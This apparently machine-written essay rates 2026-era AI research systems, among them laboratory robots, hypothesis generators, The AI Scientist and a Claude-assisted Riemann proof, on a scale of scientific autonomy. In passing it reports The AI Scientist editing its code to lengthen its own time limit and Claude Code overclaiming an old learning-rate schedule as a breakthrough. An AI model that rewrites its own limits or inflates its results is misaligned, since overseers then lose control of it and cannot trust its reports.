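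Some researchers think machines should eventually choose different research goals from people. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023) proposes that scientists first guide a system towards meaningful research and then let it search for novelty without them. It argues that a machine confined to human interests might miss results that people would have valued had they seen them. It also warns that automation without human input can easily overfit, mistaking accidents of the data for general patterns. If the paper is right about the benefits, asking experts to approve a machine's goals in advance would be a poor test, since they might reject the most valuable ones. But the same argument could be used to defend any pointless goal until someone had funded and done the research.

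### Benchmarks that supply the question

Standard tests are of little use for measuring this. Kramer and colleagues list 12 benchmarks for automated discovery and mark which of the discovery cycle's six steps each one covers.

| Step | Benchmarks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Asking a question | 3 |
| Forming a hypothesis | 8 |
| Designing an experiment | 4 |
| Running it | 6 |
| Analysing the result | 11 |
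| Communicating it | 1 |

Even three is a generous count for the first step. One of the three, SCP-116K, is a collection of 116,000 solved problems from textbooks and other academic sources. It may help train a model to reason about science, but it already supplies the questions. Another, The Well, is a large collection of physics simulations. A researcher could use it to see what a system chooses to investigate, and it is the only one of the 12 that Kramer and colleagues mark as fully open-ended, meaning it leaves room for unexplained data or new questions. But its creators' baseline tests mainly measure how well programs predict the simulations.

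The third is DiscoveryWorld, a simulated world resembling a two-dimensional role-playing game. Kramer and colleagues say it covers all six steps, but they also describe it as giving agents quests and subquests to complete. An agent may have to form its own subsidiary questions along the way, so the benchmark can test that ability, but the quest sets the objective.

The imbalance exists because a program can mark an equation right or wrong in a fraction of a second, whereas the value of a question may take years to emerge. The same difficulty arose with AM's new concepts. A test of goal-setting would have to give a system a field and a budget instead of a task, let it choose what to investigate, and record its reasons. Specialists could then judge its choice before and after the work, without knowing who had made it, and compare it with the choices of human researchers given the same field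 and budget.

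## Where do systems that run physical experiments sit today?

King's group has also used Eve, its drug-screening robot, to study yeast. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group, now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, connected Eve to language models and logical reasoning software. The university's September press release, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), describes the result as a closed-loop laboratory with minimal human intervention. That is broadly right, but the loop closed fewer times than a reader might assume.

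### How the Chalmers system finds questions

The system starts from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, such as which strains tolerate lithium poorly. It uses inductive logic programming to search these facts for rules that each cover many strains. It found 735 rules and kept 390 that picked out distinct groups of strains. A regression then linked these rules to the amino acid levels that another laboratory had measured in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

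For example, one rule covers yeast strains that tolerate lithium poorly. The regression showed that these strains tend to contain little arginine, which led to the hypothesis that extra arginine would help yeast survive lithium.

The press release credits the system with identifying promising biological questions. Like Adam, the system did this by filling in a question template that people had set. Every question it tested was whether adding a certain nutrient changes how well yeast copes with a certain stress. The researchers also limited the database to things their laboratory could change or measure.

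For each amino acid it investigated, the software took the hypothesis with the highest weight and chose a control, a second amino acid that should have no effect. Three agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then planned the test. The first wrote several versions of the plan, the second picked the best, and the third turned it into a machine-readable file. Other programs checked the file and laid out the samples. A liquid handler filled the plate, Eve grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its growth, and a mass spectrometer measured the molecules inside the cells. Software analysed the results and stored them in a database.

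In Brunnsåker and colleagues' workflow, people prepared stock solutions and reference samples, carried some plates between machines, copied files between computers that were not on a network, and reviewed every plan for safety. The researchers say the system needs no intellectual input beyond a definition of its scope and limits, but they call the workflow "not fully automated".

### What happened to nine predictions

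| Prediction | Effect on growth | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine makes caffeine more harmful | As predicted | Arginine rose inside the cells; the control had a weaker effect |
| Glutamate makes spermine more harmful | As predicted | Glutamate did not clearly rise inside the cells |
| Glutamate makes formic acid more harmful | Opposite | The control had a much larger effect |
| Glutamine makes acetic acid less harmful | Opposite | The control had an equally strong effect |
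| Lysine makes concentrated sugar more harmful | Opposite | Lysine rose inside the cells |
| Arginine makes lithium less harmful | None clear | Arginine rose inside the cells |
| Proline makes lactic acid less harmful | None clear | Proline rose inside the cells |
| Aminoadipate makes formic acid less harmful | As predicted | Aminoadipate fell inside the cells |
| Proline makes formic acid more harmful | None clear | The system reused existing data |

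Only the first prediction passed every check. Each extra millimole of arginine per litre cut the growth of caffeine-treated yeast by about a further 19 per cent. Six of the nine tests found a clear effect, and the predicted direction was right in three of those six, no better than chance. Nine tests are too few to judge the method, but the wrong predictions probably arose because the hypotheses came from correlations. Strains that tolerate lithium poorly, for example, may contain little arginine without the shortage causing the poor tolerance.

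The wrong predictions still led to some findings. For example, lysine protected yeast from concentrated sugar, which was the opposite of the hypothesis, and biologists had little direct evidence linking the two. The system is better at finding pairs of substances that interact than at predicting how.

The aminoadipate test matters most for the system's level because it depended on an earlier result. After the test of glutamate and formic acid, a regression ranked the molecules inside the cells by how well they predicted growth in the acid. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked molecule that the laboratory had in stock. Adding it improved the growth of acid-treated yeast by about 7 per cent per millimole per litre. The support for the hypothesis is weaker than this suggests, because the hypothesis required more aminoadipate inside the cells and the measurements showed less. Aminoadipate and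 formic acid are also each very toxic, so when one had nearly stopped the yeast from growing, the other could reduce growth only slightly further.

The system also used earlier results to move the ninth prediction to the back of the queue without using a plate. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the database already held data on that prediction, and those data contradicted it.

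The first seven tests would have gone ahead in the same way whatever their results. The Chalmers system therefore reaches level 3 only because of one follow-up experiment, and it is unclear from the article whether software or a person turned the ranking into the new hypothesis. If a person did, the study is at level 2. Adam, which ran several rounds of tests when it repeated the 2004 problem, is a clearer example of level 3.

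### When people do the bench work

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that leave the laboratory work to people. One was Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. The team applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss (Ghareeb, 2026). Robin searched the literature and proposed treating the disease by making a layer of cells at the back of the eye better at clearing away debris. It then selected drugs that might do this, and researchers tested them on cells.

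The results went back to Robin, which analysed them and proposed the next experiment. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, Robin identified ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use, and a second compound called KL001. It also proposed measuring which genes ripasudil switches on. Researchers ran that experiment, and Robin's analysis pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible new drug target. Robin produced all the hypotheses, analyses and figures in the main text of the Robin paper. The evidence comes from cells in dishes, so it doesn't show that ripasudil helps patients.

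The other system was Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026). Scientists give it a research objective, its agents return ranked hypotheses, and the scientists decide what to do with them. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* summarises three trials. Some of the drugs and drug combinations that Co-Scientist suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells selectively in the laboratory, at concentrations that patients could receive. Some of the targets it suggested for treating liver scarring worked in small pieces of laboratory-grown liver tissue. It also proposed a way that bacteria pass on genes for antibiotic resistance. Researchers at Imperial College London had already discovered this process but had not yet published it.

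Robin completed more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist, whose main product is a hypothesis. Robin also interpreted the data and used them to choose its next question. It closed the loop in the sense that different drug test results would presumably have led it to propose different follow-ups.

But people ran the experiments, which is also why the thrombin study could not be above level 2. One could reply that a technician who follows a machine's instructions contributes no more to the science than a robot arm does. King's 2004 robot needed such help, and excluding it for that reason would seem pedantic.

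The reply works only if the person could follow the instructions without knowing what the experiment was for. That is true of moving a plate to an incubator, but usually not of growing human retinal cells, where the biologist has to judge whether the cells are healthy, fill in details that the plan omits and decide whether to repeat an experiment that gives a strange result. These judgements affect what the machine learns, so Robin is at level 2. Describing it as "level 2, with results returned to the machine" would distinguish it from Co-Scientist, which is also at level 2.

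The scale counts how much of the cycle a machine performs, regardless of how difficult each part is. This produces an odd ranking, in which a robot that tunes the salt in a mixture is at level 3 and a system that chose a treatment strategy for an eye disease is at level 2.

Robin's developers also call their approach "semi-autonomous" in their paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) reproduces. They add that no system in biology has yet automated observation, hypothesis, experiment and analysis together, but King credits Adam with doing so in 2009.

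Nature Asia reports that both teams emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop, so they may not want more automation. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Elemento, in a commentary on the two papers, noted that the confirmed hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature. He was criticising the hypotheses' originality, which the six-level scale doesn't measure.

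### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

The best-documented case of a frontier model directing a laboratory is a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, announced in February 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. Ginkgo's cloud laboratory accepts experiments over the internet and consists of robotic carts that each hold one instrument. The task was to make a protein cheaply without living cells, using a mixture of DNA, nutrients and the contents of broken-open bacteria.

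*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a loop in which GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. A program rejected any design the laboratory could not run. Robots combined the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then received the data, wrote notes on the findings and designed the next plates. The project ran six rounds over six months, using 480 plates.

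The best mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the best published recipe ($698), and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre. The comparison relies on the earlier group's published figures, since Ginkgo did not report running the old recipe alongside the new one.

People loaded the machines, chose the objective and wrote all the laboratory protocols. When GPT-5 noted that identical wells gave very different readings, Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand and reformulated several of them. GPT-5 also suggested ingredients it did not have, and staff bought those that were commercially available. After the third round, staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. For the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a draft of the paper containing the record recipe.

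Performance jumped in the fourth round, but so many things had changed at once that nobody can say how much of the jump was due to GPT-5. Before seeing the record recipe, GPT-5 had proposed several of the ingredients that made that recipe cheap, which is separate evidence that the model understood the problem.

Some of the saving came from ingredient amounts that GPT-5 did not control. Bacterial extract and DNA made up over 90 per cent of the old recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used less of both in every mixture. From the published figures, these two ingredients cost about $1,530 per litre in the old recipe and about $1,200 in the new one. At the new yield of 3.04 grams per litre, the difference comes to about $108 per gram, or roughly two-fifths of the $276 saved. GPT-5 was more responsible for the fall in the cost of the other ingredients, from $60 to $26 per gram, and partly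 responsible for the higher yield.

The system is at level 3. GPT-5 used earlier results to choose thousands of mixtures, and robots tested them, all within one narrow problem. Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 from writing protocols so that it would work on the biology instead of debugging robots. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars.

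### Google's self-correcting prototype

In October 2026 Google described a laboratory agent built on a framework called VERID. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang Mengran, 2026) reports that the agent designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot, reads the results and revises its next designs. The framework keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including how much liquid each well holds and how many pipette tips remain. Before the robot moves, the software checks that it won't hit anything or draw up air.

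In one experiment, the agent searched for molecules that recognise myoglobin, a muscle protein. It appeared to have found better ones, but a control showed that they did not really recognise the target. The agent changed its design rules, and its next round did better. Without the control, it would have based later designs on a false success, as A-Lab did when it misread its X-ray patterns.

Researchers still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robot, and Google calls the system a research prototype. These checks keep the loop open if reviewers reject plans that look scientifically unpromising, because they are then choosing experiments, but not if they review only for safety and approve every plan. Based on the available description, the agent is at level 3, though a count of the plans that people changed would make this placement more certain.

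### Why the loop turns slowly

Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". They contrast biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can check a candidate solution at almost no cost and often immediately. A biological test is slow and expensive, and it answers only part of the question. In the future they propose, scientists still choose which experiments to pursue, while AI keeps track of the evidence.

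*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, counts only nine systems that close the loop. A physical experiment validated the loop of only one, CAMEO, which searched for new materials in 2020 and did not use a language model.

The time each test takes limits how often a machine can learn from its results. The Chalmers and Ginkgo experiments each needed about 20 hours of growth or reaction before the final measurements. Running more samples in parallel gives a machine more data per round but no more chances to revise its plan. The Ginkgo project tested tens of thousands of mixtures, but GPT-5 had only five chances to use one round's results to plan the next.

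Noise makes each round less informative. Early in the Ginkgo project, readings from identical wells varied by more than 40 per cent on some plates. With four copies of each mixture, the uncertainty in the difference between two averages was about 28 per cent. A mixture that was really 20 per cent better could easily look worse. After the staff fixed the stock solutions, typical variation fell to 17 per cent and that uncertainty to about 12 per cent. Getting the same precision without the fix would have required between five and six times as many wells. Noise is especially harmful when a machine picks the best of thousands of options, because some of those it picks will have scored well only by chance.

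A fast test may also measure something slightly different from what people want. The Ginkgo robots worked with tiny wells, but the headline result came from larger tubes that people filled by hand and that let in more oxygen. The mixture with the lowest cost in tubes made 3.04 grams per litre there but only 0.29 in the wells. Among the six best mixtures, the one with the highest yield in the wells had the second-lowest yield in the tubes. The well readings were very noisy, so six mixtures don't establish a pattern, but they show why a loop that uses only the fast test may choose the wrong mixture.

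Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing a suitable subject. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) uses short strands of DNA that bind to chosen targets, because one fast experiment can measure many of them, including those that fail to bind. When tests against several targets showed that the strands had begun sticking to everything, the agents found the cause in the sequencing data and switched to other families of shapes. Most areas of medicine have no test this quick or informative.

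Failures cause a different kind of delay. King wants future systems to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment, and the Chalmers results show why this is difficult. Glutamate did not clearly build up inside the cells when the robot added it, so those tests provided little evidence about the effects of high glutamate. The robot took the measurements that revealed this problem, but the researchers interpreted them. They suggest a language model might do this in future.

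The aptamer agents and Google's prototype detected failures that were visible in their results. Equipment faults are harder to detect, because a blocked nozzle and a useless molecule may both produce a low reading. GPT-5 detected that its data were too noisy, but people discovered that ingredients were coming out of solution and that the robot was dispensing some liquids inaccurately. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that laboratories now run such machines day and night, and that graduate students fix them, sometimes from bed.

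Some of this work may soon need fewer people. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) presents a common way for AI agents to operate instruments from different manufacturers. Anthropic reports that the standard cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and that agents can sometimes recover from hardware errors on their own. The standard won't shorten biological steps such as growing yeast.

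### Does any system now reach level 4?

Kramer and colleagues found no system at level 4 in 2025, and none of the 2026 systems described here meets all the conditions for that level.

| System | Does a machine run the closed loop? | In several domains? | Does it set its own goals? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers yeast system | Yes, for one follow-up | No | No, it fills in a fixed form of question | 3 |
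| Robin | No, people run the experiments | No | Partly, it asked how a drug works | 2 |
| Co-Scientist | No, people run the experiments | No, though it forms hypotheses in several | No, scientists supply the objective | 2 |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | Yes | No | No, but it asked for new ingredients | 3 |
| Google's VERID agent | Yes, under supervision | No | No | 3 |

Of these systems, Robin comes closest to setting its own goals, although it is at one of the lower levels of automation. People specified the disease, but Robin chose the strategy and then added a secondary question about how ripasudil works. GPT-5 requested ingredients, which gave it more options but didn't change its objective.

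King wrote in August 2026 that no existing system matches a first-rate human scientist in breadth, depth or open-ended autonomy. Level 4 is a much lower standard, so this claim doesn't rule out a level 4 system. He also observed that people still largely determine the instruments, materials, form of the hypotheses, objectives and permitted actions in advance, which is relevant to whether a system meets level 4.

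An agent like Robin could in principle direct a laboratory like Ginkgo's. The combination would close the loop and might raise its own subsidiary questions, but it would still have to meet the condition about domains. Ginkgo can rearrange its carts for other kinds of biology, but its staff wrote every protocol for the GPT-5 project, and somebody would have to write new ones for a new domain.

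## Where do systems that work only on computers sit today?

A research agent that studies machine learning can write its own experiments, run them and read the results, because the experiments are programs. GPT-5, by contrast, needed Ginkgo's staff to write every laboratory protocol. In mathematics, software can take the place of an experiment by checking that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it. Neither kind of test needs a technician or a 20-hour wait for yeast to grow, so a system that works only on computers can close the loop more easily than Adam could and repeat it many more times.

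### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

The best-documented research agent is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of running it.

In the template mode, people supply a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and one or two sample ideas. The system proposes variations, writes an experimental plan for each, and scores each out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility. It is instructed to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish. It searches an index of academic papers for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that resemble published work.

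It then plans up to five experiments on a surviving idea and runs them in order. A coding assistant changes the program and, if it crashes, reads the error message and tries again, up to four times. The system takes notes on each result and uses them to guide later steps. Finally, it fills in a conference paper template section by section and reviews the paper. Each paper cost about $10 to $15. Out of 51 ideas on one topic, the best language model turned 37 into finished papers, while GPT-4o turned only 16 into papers. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

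In the open-ended mode, people supply a theme and no program. The system writes proposals that look like the abstracts of papers, then writes its code from scratch and works through four stages:

1. It gets a basic version of the experiment running.
2. It tunes the settings.
3. It carries out the main research plan.
4. It removes parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter.

Each stage is a search through a branching tree of experiments. Suppose the first version of a program runs but learns slowly. The system might create three new versions from it, each with a different change. If one crashes, the system tries to fix it in a further version. If another learns faster, the system is more likely to build on it, because a language model ranks the working versions by their scores, learning curves and plots. At the end of a stage, the model picks one version to start the next.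 Each experiment may take up to an hour, and the whole process takes from several hours to more than 15.

The opposite result would have sent the system down a different branch without a person stepping in, so the loop is closed. Both modes cover the six steps of the discovery cycle within machine learning, which puts The AI Scientist at level 3.

### One acceptance out of three

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the open-ended mode to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop covered deep-learning ideas that had failed. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were written by a machine, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed in advance.

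The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. The result shows that the system could write a paper of workshop standard, but not that it could do so regularly. The team's own reviewers thought none of the system's three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent of submissions. The language models in the system are also old now.

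People did a good deal of choosing before the papers reached the reviewers.

| Paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed way to help networks combine what they learn | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Mislabelled training data | 25, shared with the previous paper | 6 | 7 |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |

For each paper, people picked one idea, one attempt and one write-up. They checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and tested what it was supposed to, and that the formatting was right. For the third paper, they also chose the datasets and changed the instructions to favour practical subjects such as agriculture.

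Yamada and colleagues argue that this filtering only saved money, since the system would have written the same three papers anyway, along with many worse ones. That fairly answers doubts about whether the system wrote the papers. But people found the one good write-up among 24 and decided which finished attempts anyone else would see. That selection is also part of research, so the system closed the loop only within each attempt.

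The accepted paper also had faults that its reviewers missed. About 57 per cent of its test examples were also in the training data, which makes test scores unreliable. The team's own reviewers complained that readers might think the method acted on the network's internal state, when it acted on the inputs, and one workshop reviewer made that mistake in their summary.

To judge papers in bulk, the team built an Automated Reviewer, which it describes as performing on a par with people. The comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of a reviewer's success rates on papers that a conference accepted and papers that it rejected. The program scored 69 per cent and people 66. They got there by opposite mistakes, though:

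| | Accepts papers that should fail | Rejects papers that should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 17 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Automated Reviewer | 45 per cent | 17 per cent |

The comparison is rough because the two rows come from different conferences. Still, the program is much more lenient, which is a drawback for judging machine-written papers because they are cheap to produce in large numbers.

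### From a problem to a topic

Later systems differ in how much of the goal people set for them. ScientistTwo, from Google, is given the most. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe its task as a function that takes a scientific problem, which it does not produce itself, and returns a paper and its code. In their tests, the problems came from 107 papers at leading conferences. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, notes that the datasets and measures of success were supplied with the problems.

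Given a problem, the system lists the weaknesses of the best human method, generates ideas for fixing them and ranks the ideas by novelty. It tries the top ideas on a small part of the data, drops the poor ones and runs the rest in full. In later rounds it revises ideas based on what worked and what failed, and adds some untried ones so that it doesn't get stuck near its first attempts. Another agent then reviews the draft paper, and the system runs further experiments to answer the criticism.

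ScientistTwo improved on the human method for 86 of the 107 problems, by 25.2 per cent on average. That average is hard to interpret because the size of an improvement depends on the measure used. Cutting an error rate from 2 to 1 per cent is a 50 per cent improvement, but the same change measured as accuracy, from 98 to 99 per cent, is an improvement of about 1 per cent. The system's papers also scored above the average accepted paper at two leading conferences, but an AI reviewer gave those scores, and the system had already revised each paper to satisfy an AI reviewer of its own. It is clear enough, though, that the system runs a closed loop and reaches level 3.

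Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist needs only a written brief. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turn the brief into an experimental design, a starting program and a second program that scores each attempt. People can write all of these themselves, but when the agents do, they set their own measure of success, which people set in most level 3 systems. Other agents check that the scoring program fits the brief and that the final test uses different data from the search. The second check guards against the kind of overlap that spoiled the workshop paper.

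Several workers then pursue different hypotheses in parallel. In each cycle, one agent writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a checklist, and a second agent carries out the plan. Because the roles are separate, the second agent can't quietly change the hypothesis to fit the result.

Lange and colleagues still want people involved because fully autonomous research agents, they write, have a limited "ideation radius" and search short-sightedly. Such an agent keeps making small improvements until it finds no more nearby, even if a very different approach would work better, and it may end up only adjusting settings. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests of leading agents, which began with varied ideas and then narrowed to exhaustive tuning. Claude Code repeatedly presented a long-established learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough.

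The Agentic Scientist is at level 3 when it runs without people. In that mode, it produced an optimisation method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven simulated control tasks not used in training. But the best outside evidence of its quality is its one accepted conference paper, which came from the mode where researchers work alongside it.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University in Japan also had agents formulate the research question. A person supplied only the research area, in one or two sentences. Each of five consecutive runs on a laptop then produced a revised paper with no further research input from people. AI reviewers rated all five papers at or near workshop level, though the reviewers' leniency is a reason to discount those ratings. Fujimura reported every run, so the results are not a selection of the best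 ones.

Over 13 earlier runs, changes to the one or two sentences coincided with large shifts in what the questions were about. The agents chose the question, but Fujimura had first used those runs to settle on an area, new technology applied to a social problem.

### What outside testers found

When developers evaluate their own systems, they choose the tasks and often the judges. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

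Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 of credit for the language model and more for computing. The human authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Colleagues surveyed beforehand had estimated a 30 per cent chance of a weak acceptance or better.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every fault in their software, although nine of the eleven colleagues who answered had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and abandoned them within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more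 than half of their language model credit unspent.

AI reviewers had raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. The same reviewer scored ScientistTwo's papers above the average accepted paper.

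The agents presented their work badly too. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, one over the conference's limit, which would have got them rejected without review. The paper on personas cited 16 sources and had no figures in its main text, whereas the human authors' paper cited 52 and had 15 figures. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative ones. They also produced a few minor findings that interested the human authors. One was that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

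Two papers are a small sample, and graders who knew that a machine had written the work may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, so the choice of model doesn't explain them. Like A-Lab, these agents closed the loop but drew the wrong conclusions. They are still at level 3 on the six-level scale, because a negative result changed what they did next and people intervened only to fix a bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

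ScientistTwo succeeded on 80 per cent of its problems, but its task was different from the one that led to these rejections. It only had to improve on a published method, by any amount on the published measure. A short-sighted search is best at finding this kind of improvement, close to a known method. Kirgis and colleagues asked for an answer to an open question, in a paper good enough for a leading conference.

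Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that people remained involved even where AI had taken over some components.

Epoch AI, a research group, divides a leading AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A company could automate most of these tasks and still have a person choose every experiment.

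A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Such help can matter a great deal while people still make the main decisions, so the two statements are compatible. The October finding is the better guide to autonomy because it covers the whole process.

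### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual estimate is about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the gap can never grow much faster than the square root of the value, which is 1,000 for a million.

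People had already identified this problem. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, the Clay Mathematics Institute later offered $1 million for a solution, and Alpöge had wanted to work on it since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account of the work. He guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine. Late in the argument, Claude made a crucial suggestion, which was to use a chain of √*X* theta lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Theta lifts are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, and a sum up to a million would need a thousand of them. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

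The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a different account, in which a high-school dropout typed three words into Claude. The work is at level 2 if Alpöge steered the search between attempts, because a person was then making some of the scientific decisions, and at level 3 if three words were enough, because people then supplied only the problem. Level 2 is better supported, since Alpöge's account is first-hand and names particular mathematical choices. Readers can't tell from the proof which account is right. They would need a list of every human intervention, like the one Kirgis and colleagues kept.

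Nobody is likely to read the proof, which is about 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of an argument. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library, endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

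The theorem has a proof, but communication, the last step of the discovery cycle, is unfinished. Other mathematicians can use the result, since they now know that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet learn the method from the proof. Communication got further with an earlier AI proof, of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, because human experts explained it, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

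Other mathematical systems leave more of the search to machines. In Station, the subject of *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), people choose the tasks, agents look for constructions and proofs, and a program scores the results. A supervising agent makes the others keep to an approved direction for at least 60 units of the system's time, but has instructions never to suggest a direction itself. Lenat similarly made EURISKO stay with a topic. Station is at level 3 because people choose the tasks and machines do the rest.

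The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything one can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. That is plausible for tasks such as making a program run faster, but less clear for the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, where the agents struggled to decide what would count as a good test. Lean immediately flags a failed step, but the agents had no such check to show that their datasets were too small to justify giving up an idea.

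### Does a loop without a laboratory count?

The AI Scientist doesn't work with physical samples, so its place at level 3 depends on whether a computation can be an experiment. It can when the claim is about how a neural network learns, because running the network tests the claim, just as growing yeast did for Adam. In biology, a program that uses only existing data can only analyse other people's measurements or simulate new ones. For example, a program could search DNA databases for new enzymes, but finding out what an enzyme does takes living cells or purified proteins.

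Kramer and colleagues' definition of level 3 doesn't require physical experiments. King's definition of an AI scientist explicitly allows "physical or computational" experiments, although he also writes that genuine AI scientists must ultimately connect their hypotheses to interventions in the world. The sensible rule is to count a computational loop as level 3 when it studies a computation or a piece of mathematics. When the program only models cells or materials, a person still has to run the real experiment, and the system stays at level 2 until a machine can run it instead.

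Software that tunes a network's settings has for many years used each result to choose the next trial, but it falls short of level 3 because it doesn't ask a question or communicate an answer, which are two steps of the cycle. Research agents that have narrowed to tuning do write a paper at the end, so they stay at level 3, much as a robot that only adjusts the salt in a mixture does. They give more reason than the tuning software does to object that level 3 is too easy to reach.

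| System | What people supplied | Does a machine run the closed loop? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | A program or a theme, and the choice of papers to submit | Yes | 3 |
| ScientistTwo | A problem, datasets and measures of success | Yes | 3 |
| The Agentic Scientist, running alone | A brief | Yes | 3 |
| Fujimura's agents | A research area | Unclear, since a revised paper need not mean new experiments | 2 or 3 |
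| The agents of Kirgis and colleagues | A question and a budget | Yes | 3 |
| Station | Selected mathematical tasks | Yes | 3 |
| Claude and the Riemann hypothesis | The problem and part of the strategy | No, by Alpöge's account | 2 |

Systems that work only on computers are closer to Level 4 than laboratory systems are. If limited goal-setting means formulating subsidiary questions within a broad field, as in King's later scale, The AI Scientist's open-ended mode already does some of it, and Fujimura's agents do more. Their proposals may be weaker than they look, since machine-generated ideas in the Stanford studies lost their lead once people carried them out. That wouldn't change the systems' level, however, because the scale doesn't measure the quality of a goal.

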